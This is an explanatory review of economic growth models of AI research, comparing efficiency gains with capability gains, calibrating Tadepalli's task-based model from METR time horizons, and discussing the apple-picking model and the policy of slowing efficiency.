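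At the cheapest point, 1% more training must cost exactly as much as it saves. If it saves x per cent of running compute, then

training compute = x × running compute

Suppose 1% more training compute saves x% of running compute. If x is 1, training and running should get equal shares of the total. If x is 2, training should get two thirds. One should get more than ten times as much compute as the other only if x is above 10 or below 0.1, and Epoch AI finds no support for such extreme values in the measured techniques.

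OpenAI's use of compute at the time seemed to fit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers then trained leading models on around 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes about three times as much compute as a generated one. Training a leading model and running OpenAI's models for a year therefore each took roughly the compute needed to generate 30 to 40 trillion tokens. This check is rough because it ignores differences between the models OpenAI was running.

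A laboratory whose AI systems do research faces a similar problem, except that it also wants more output from the same chips. In Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a company can double its output by running twice as many copies of a model. For the same total compute, it can instead double the training compute, which doubles output without using more compute to run the model. Doing both would quadruple output with only twice the total compute, so a laboratory could get increasing returns from more chips even without new algorithms. This works only while training compute can replace running compute, often over a range of a few orders of magnitude.

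The spending rule still leaves out experiments, which compete for the same chips. It also minimises the cost of today's performance without accounting for how today's choice affects later research, which the switching rule covers.

### Capability gains that later become efficiency gains

In the two-part model, capability and efficiency are separate achievements, but developers often turn one into the other over time. A new ability usually starts out expensive. Ord has argued elsewhere that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improves reasoning models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Users pay for those longer outputs every time they run the model. Ord estimated that developers need 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from using 100 times more compute to run the model.

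Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the cost persists. Developers can distil a large model's new ability into a smaller model, or teach models to reason more briefly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

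Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be less reliable elsewhere, so the real decline may be slower. Epoch AI considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure uncertain because it comes from a few points read off charts with no numbers on one axis.

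This conversion makes it harder to measure the growth rate used in the switching rule. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites price declines of 9- to 900-fold a year for fixed performance, but these include the effects of cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training that developers used to make models cheaper to run. For better algorithms alone, it cites a rate of about 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. If an AI workforce improved its own efficiency at that rate, then under the rule it would switch to capability about ten months before its deadline. Across the interval, the switch would come between 6 and 28 months before the deadline.

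A more recent figure suggests slower growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore grew about 1.8-fold, though some of that could come from chips better suited to running agents. At that rate, the switch would come about 21 months before the end.

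Both dates assume that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. While people still do much of the research, such a gain adds less than 1%, so a laboratory should move to capability sooner.

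## Can fast efficiency gains make up for slow capability gains, or the reverse?

While people still do part of the research, cheaper AI labour helps only with the tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance organisation GovAI, presents a model based on this limit. In the model, efficiency gains cannot make up for a lack of capability gains, or the reverse.

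Tadepalli objects to models that add all research labour into a single total. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only the total counts, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, so he replaces the single total with a set of different tasks.

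### Research as a set of tasks

The approach comes from growth economics. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) divides research into tasks such as analysing data and running experiments. Machines can do some of these tasks, and people have to do the rest. Here, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one research task can replace another. It is below one because the tasks are complements.

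This gives research a version of Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to become a smaller share of the economy, while slower-growing industries become a larger share. Overall growth then depends on work that is essential but hard to improve. In AI research, if writing code took almost no effort, the pace of progress would depend on the work people still had to do.

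Aghion and colleagues find that a single wave of automation raises research output once but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, as long as ideas get harder to find. But if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and research output can keep growing exponentially.

The running example shows how little automation this might take. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, a human team had to grow sixfold over 30 years to keep software improving by 1% a month. If σ is 0.61 and AI labour is plentiful, a team of fixed size could keep up the same pace if AI took over about 0.2% of the remaining tasks each month. After 30 years, AI would be doing half of them. (This is an illustrative calculation.)

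In Aghion and colleagues' model, if tasks are complements, growth can become infinite by a fixed date only with full automation. They take the speed of automation as given, but in Tadepalli's model that speed depends on the technology that research produces, so automation can speed up as research does.

### One level of technology, two effects

Tadepalli keeps the central equation but replaces the number of researchers with research output. A is now a general level of AI technology, with no natural unit. It determines both capability and efficiency:

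share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

AI output per unit of computing power = c · A^η

Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, so it rises as the human-only share falls. A 1% rise in A shrinks the human-only share by μ (mu) per cent and makes AI labour η (eta) per cent more efficient. The number of people and the stock of chips stay fixed, and the chips here only run AI researchers. Multiplying the stock of chips by the efficiency of AI labour gives the size of the AI workforce in researcher-equivalents.

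Because both effects come from the same A, this model, unlike the two-part model, doesn't let a laboratory choose between them.

The definitions also differ slightly from everyday ones. If an AI system starts to write better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable. Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, because he assumes that doing a task very well is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower cost. He admits that this brings back some of the problem with the students and Radford, since many mediocre attempts at a single task can still replace one brilliant one. He finds that easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

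### Why each kind of progress fails alone

In the model, a laboratory assigns people and AI systems to tasks to maximize research output. The table shows that output as a multiple of what the people would produce without AI, with σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. The figures are illustrative calculations from his formulas.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce 10 times the human one | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
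|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 times | 5.5 times | 5.8 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 11 times | 68 times | 207 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 11 times | 101 times | 960 times | 134,000 times |

Suppose efficiency rises but capability stays at 50%. Going from 10 AI researchers per person to an unlimited number raises output only from 4.3 times to about 6 times the original level. The people have already moved to the half of the work that AI can't do, and they hold up everything else. The general limit is

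maximum research output = L ÷ (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. With σ at 0.61, the exponent is about 2.6, so halving the human-only share raises the limit about sixfold.

If the AI workforce stays at ten times the human one, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because output can't exceed that of 11 researchers for every original one. The same AI workforce has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less of it. Once AI can do more than about 91% of the tasks, output is higher if some people return to work that AI could do.

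Research keeps getting harder for an AI workforce that never grows, just as it does for a human team of fixed size. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because both supply the additional researchers that increasingly hard problems require.

The limits in the table depend heavily on σ. If σ were zero, unlimited AI labour would multiply output by only 2 with half of the tasks automated and by 10 with 90% automated. If σ were 0.83, the multipliers would be 59 and about 760,000. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated this σ, and takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy. Whitfill and Wu's estimates are only indirect evidence, since they concern computing power for experiments rather than for running AI researchers.

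### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

For AI progress to keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff, two ratios must both exceed one:

efficiency returns = λ · η ÷ β

capability returns = λ · μ ÷ ((1 − σ) · β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times the AI workforce doubles when cumulative research doubles. They are the returns to research, r, applied to running efficiency. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for the same doubling of research. Dividing by 1 − σ makes the capability condition easier to meet when tasks can partly replace each other.

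In the long run, only the lower of the efficiency and capability returns matters. If efficiency returns are 3 and capability returns are 0.8, the work that still needs people increasingly holds up research, and progress slows however efficient AI labour becomes. If the returns are reversed, AI can do almost every task, but there aren't enough AI researchers to keep up as problems get harder.

Forethought starts instead from AI systems that can already do all AI research, so its condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on the returns to software research. In Tadepalli's model, AI never reaches 100% of the tasks, but acceleration can still sustain itself because the share that only humans can do keeps shrinking. The quantity to measure is therefore the speed of automation, which forecasters can observe today.

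### From time horizons to a share of research

Tadepalli can't measure μ and η directly, because A has no unit. But like r, both returns can be calculated from growth rates when progress is steady:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so the human-only share is the hardest quantity to estimate. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but published only totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates the share from METR's time horizon.

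He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He weights tasks by the hours they take, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. He also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than T hours is proportional to T^(−k). A higher k means less of the work is in very long tasks.

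Each doubling of the horizon then leaves people with 2^(−k) of their remaining work. With his estimate of 1.31 for k, that is about 40%, and AI takes over the rest. In METR's tests, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the total hours. On the fitted curve, people would still do about 30% of the work at a horizon of eight hours and 12% at 16 hours.

Computing power also helped to lengthen the horizon, and in this model it stays fixed. Tadepalli therefore counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software. His six inputs, with growth rates converted to yearly factors, are:

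| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency on a fixed task | 2.5-fold | 1.5- to 7.5-fold |
| Growth of research staff | 2.4-fold | 1.9- to 3.2-fold |
| Growth of time horizon | 6.9-fold | 4.8- to 10.6-fold |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Tail index (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The estimate of k relies on very few long tasks. METR's tests include 96 research and software tasks with suitable human completion times, but only 15 took more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. If Tadepalli includes tasks down to one hour, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. Data from experienced open-source developers give a k of 1.87, but researchers asked those developers to choose tasks of two hours or less.

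Capability returns are less fragile than this suggests. They are 3.45 at the baseline, and lowering either k to 0.52 or σ to zero reduces them to about 1.4, which is still above one. Lowering both would reduce them to about 0.5.

The assumption that task length alone determines what AI can do is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents, for example, did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to run and serve models. METR's tests also have clear goals and automatic scoring. If real research contains short tasks that AI still can't do, AI with a longer horizon will automate less of it than the curve predicts.

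### Why efficiency is the closer call

Efficiency returns are 1.07 at the baseline, barely above one. The underlying rate combines four estimates. The estimate based on the falling price of running open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, gets half the weight because it is closest to running efficiency in the growth model. The other half is split equally among three estimates based on training, two for language models and one for computer vision.

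The lowest of these estimates by far, about 9% efficiency growth a year, counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on a model's scale. Leaving it out would raise efficiency returns to about 1.26, and relying on the price estimate alone would raise them to 1.36. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort would lower them to 0.8, so the choice of data can easily move the result across the threshold.

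Tadepalli draws 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from their ranges. The results are:

| Quantity | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ lie mostly below their baseline values. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. In 37%, efficiency alone prevents self-sustaining acceleration, and in 7%, capability alone does. Returns are lower for efficiency than for capability in 80% of draws.

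In the running example, the difference between the baseline of 1.07 and the median of 0.99 is hard to notice. Suppose β is 0.5, A starts to improve by 1% a month, and the lower return governs progress from the beginning. After 30 years, technology is 47 times as good in one case and 35 times as good in the other, even though the first counts as self-sustaining acceleration and the second doesn't. The ends of the 95% interval are another matter. At 0.44, technology is 12 times as good after 30 years, and at 2.21, it becomes infinitely good after about 14. (These are illustrative calculations.)

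Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variation in whether acceleration occurs. Knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Why 49% is not a probability

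The 49% is the share of random draws that meet both conditions, and Tadepalli says it isn't the chance of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges for those draws to cover the published evidence. Different ranges would give a different share, even with the same model and no new facts about AI.

Tadepalli sets the width of the efficiency range by averaging the uncertainty each source reports, which leaves out how much the estimates differ between sources. The range runs from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, so the estimate of 9% a year falls far below it. The simulation therefore almost never uses values that low, although efficiency returns would be only about 0.1 if that estimate were right.

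In the other direction, the range for research effort excludes the growth rate of research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which is about 23% a year, much slower than at the leading laboratories. If progress depends on all of these people, efficiency returns would be above 4. Other estimates of r also faced the problem of whose work to count, and the random draws don't settle it.

Tadepalli also measures staff growth mostly since late 2022 but the price decline only from April 2024 to November 2025. If efficiency was improving unusually fast in those months, the ratio is too high. The calibration also assumes that AI did little of the research in the years it covers. If AI was already doing a meaningful share, research effort grew faster than staff numbers, and both returns are too high.

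Besides these problems with data, every draw relies on the model being correct. The model leaves out shortages of experimental compute, which could stop an acceleration even when both conditions hold.

The model may also be too pessimistic. If AI systems became much better than the best people at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this only as greater efficiency at that one task. Some forecasts of rapid progress rely heavily on such superhuman judgement. The model also can't describe what happens once AI does all the research, which some experts expect within a few years. Tadepalli says that would require a different model.

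### Measuring the feedback without a list of tasks

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet write down how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce research. That depends on how much extra intelligence helps and how AI differs from people, both of which they think researchers understand poorly. They therefore measure the total effect of better AI on research effort, which doesn't require knowing which tasks AI can do.

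This avoids the Pareto distribution and the unmeasured σ, but it requires information that only AI companies have, and a measured effect may not last. In the paper's framework, more capable AI could add less and less if the computing power for running it grew too slowly, much as in Tadepalli's case of capability without efficiency. In a note about the paper for METR (2026), two of its authors call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the paper and describe their calibration as very loose.

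### If AI labour is already abundant

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) take almost the opposite view of what is scarce. In their analogy, possible improvements are apples on a tree, and AI agents are robots that can reach only the lower branches. There are plenty of robots, so making them cheaper to run doesn't help much. Progress depends on how high they can reach, which represents their capability.

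Let q be the share of improvements within an agent's reach. If a laboratory spends x on agents and y on people, and they find improvements at rates a and b, then

share of improvements left = q · e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − q) · e^(−b·y)

More spending on agents shrinks only the part within reach. Suppose that part is half of all the improvements, and agents find them ten times as fast as people for the same money. A budget with which people alone would find 10% of the improvements lets agents find 33%. With a budget large enough for people to find half, agents do about equally well. With one large enough for people to find 90%, agents still find only half. (These figures are illustrative.)

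A laboratory should therefore spend on agents first and switch to people once the next dollar would buy as many improvements from people as from agents. In the same example, the switch comes when agents have made about 89% of the improvements within their reach. A better model then makes another set of improvements, so progress comes in jumps. In the other growth models, better AI raises the rate of progress for as long as people use it.

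Cunningham and Shetty cite several cases in which agents improved on good human work but didn't find deep ideas. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which made training about 11% faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two changes contributed by AI each cut training time by about 1%, while Muon, a training method invented by people, cut it by 21%. Another agent made a program 142 times as fast, but mainly by replacing plain Python code with standard library routines.

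This evidence dates from early 2026 and comes partly from public anecdotes. Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's contribution at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. Either way, they argue that the contribution isn't additive, so running the agent twice won't double the progress.

The model can still produce self-sustaining acceleration. In one version, each generation of agents makes every improvement it can, which lets the next generation make improvements that were out of reach. Acceleration continues without people if there are enough improvements just beyond each generation's reach. This means each doubling of the time horizon has to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation.

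Agents' reach in the apple-picking model and AI capability in Tadepalli's model both set a limit that cheaper AI can't remove. Below that limit, an automated task in Tadepalli's model remains useful indefinitely, because research always requires more of it. In the apple-picking model, however, each easy improvement can be found only once, so even a large automated share might eventually add little until a better AI model arrived.

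The abundance of AI labour may change over time. Coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute has grown rapidly, which suggests that the company had been using few chips for them. If that share keeps rising, agents will start to take chips away from experiments, and the amount of compute agents need will matter more.

### Would slowing efficiency work better as policy?

Because efficiency is usually the weaker condition, Tadepalli concludes that a government that wanted to prevent self-sustaining acceleration could concentrate on slowing efficiency gains. In his model, keeping efficiency returns at or below one is enough, however fast capability improves. This requires lowering them by about 6% from the baseline. Capability returns would have to fall by more than two thirds before they affected long-run acceleration.

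The required 6% cut in efficiency returns depends on the estimate of how fast efficiency is improving. At the baseline staff growth, this cut would slow efficiency growth from about 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold a year, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. At the top of the 95% interval, the required cut is about 60%. If capability is the weaker condition, as it is in 20% of draws, a small cut in efficiency returns might have no effect on long-run acceleration.

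The recommendation also concerns the long run, but a government might care more about the next few years. Suppose AI can do half of the research tasks and the AI workforce is 1,000 times as large as the human one. Making the AI ten times less efficient would lower research output only from 5.8 to 5.5 times the level without AI, whereas stopping capability from rising to 90% of tasks would prevent output from growing to 207 times that level. Efficiency is the better target only once AI can do most tasks and a shortage of AI labour has become the main limit.

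A regulator would also need a way to slow efficiency gains without slowing all AI research. The model doesn't include one, and much of the relevant work happens inside companies. Tadepalli's more immediate recommendation is to measure how fast efficiency improves in the most advanced models, and how that rate responds to research effort.
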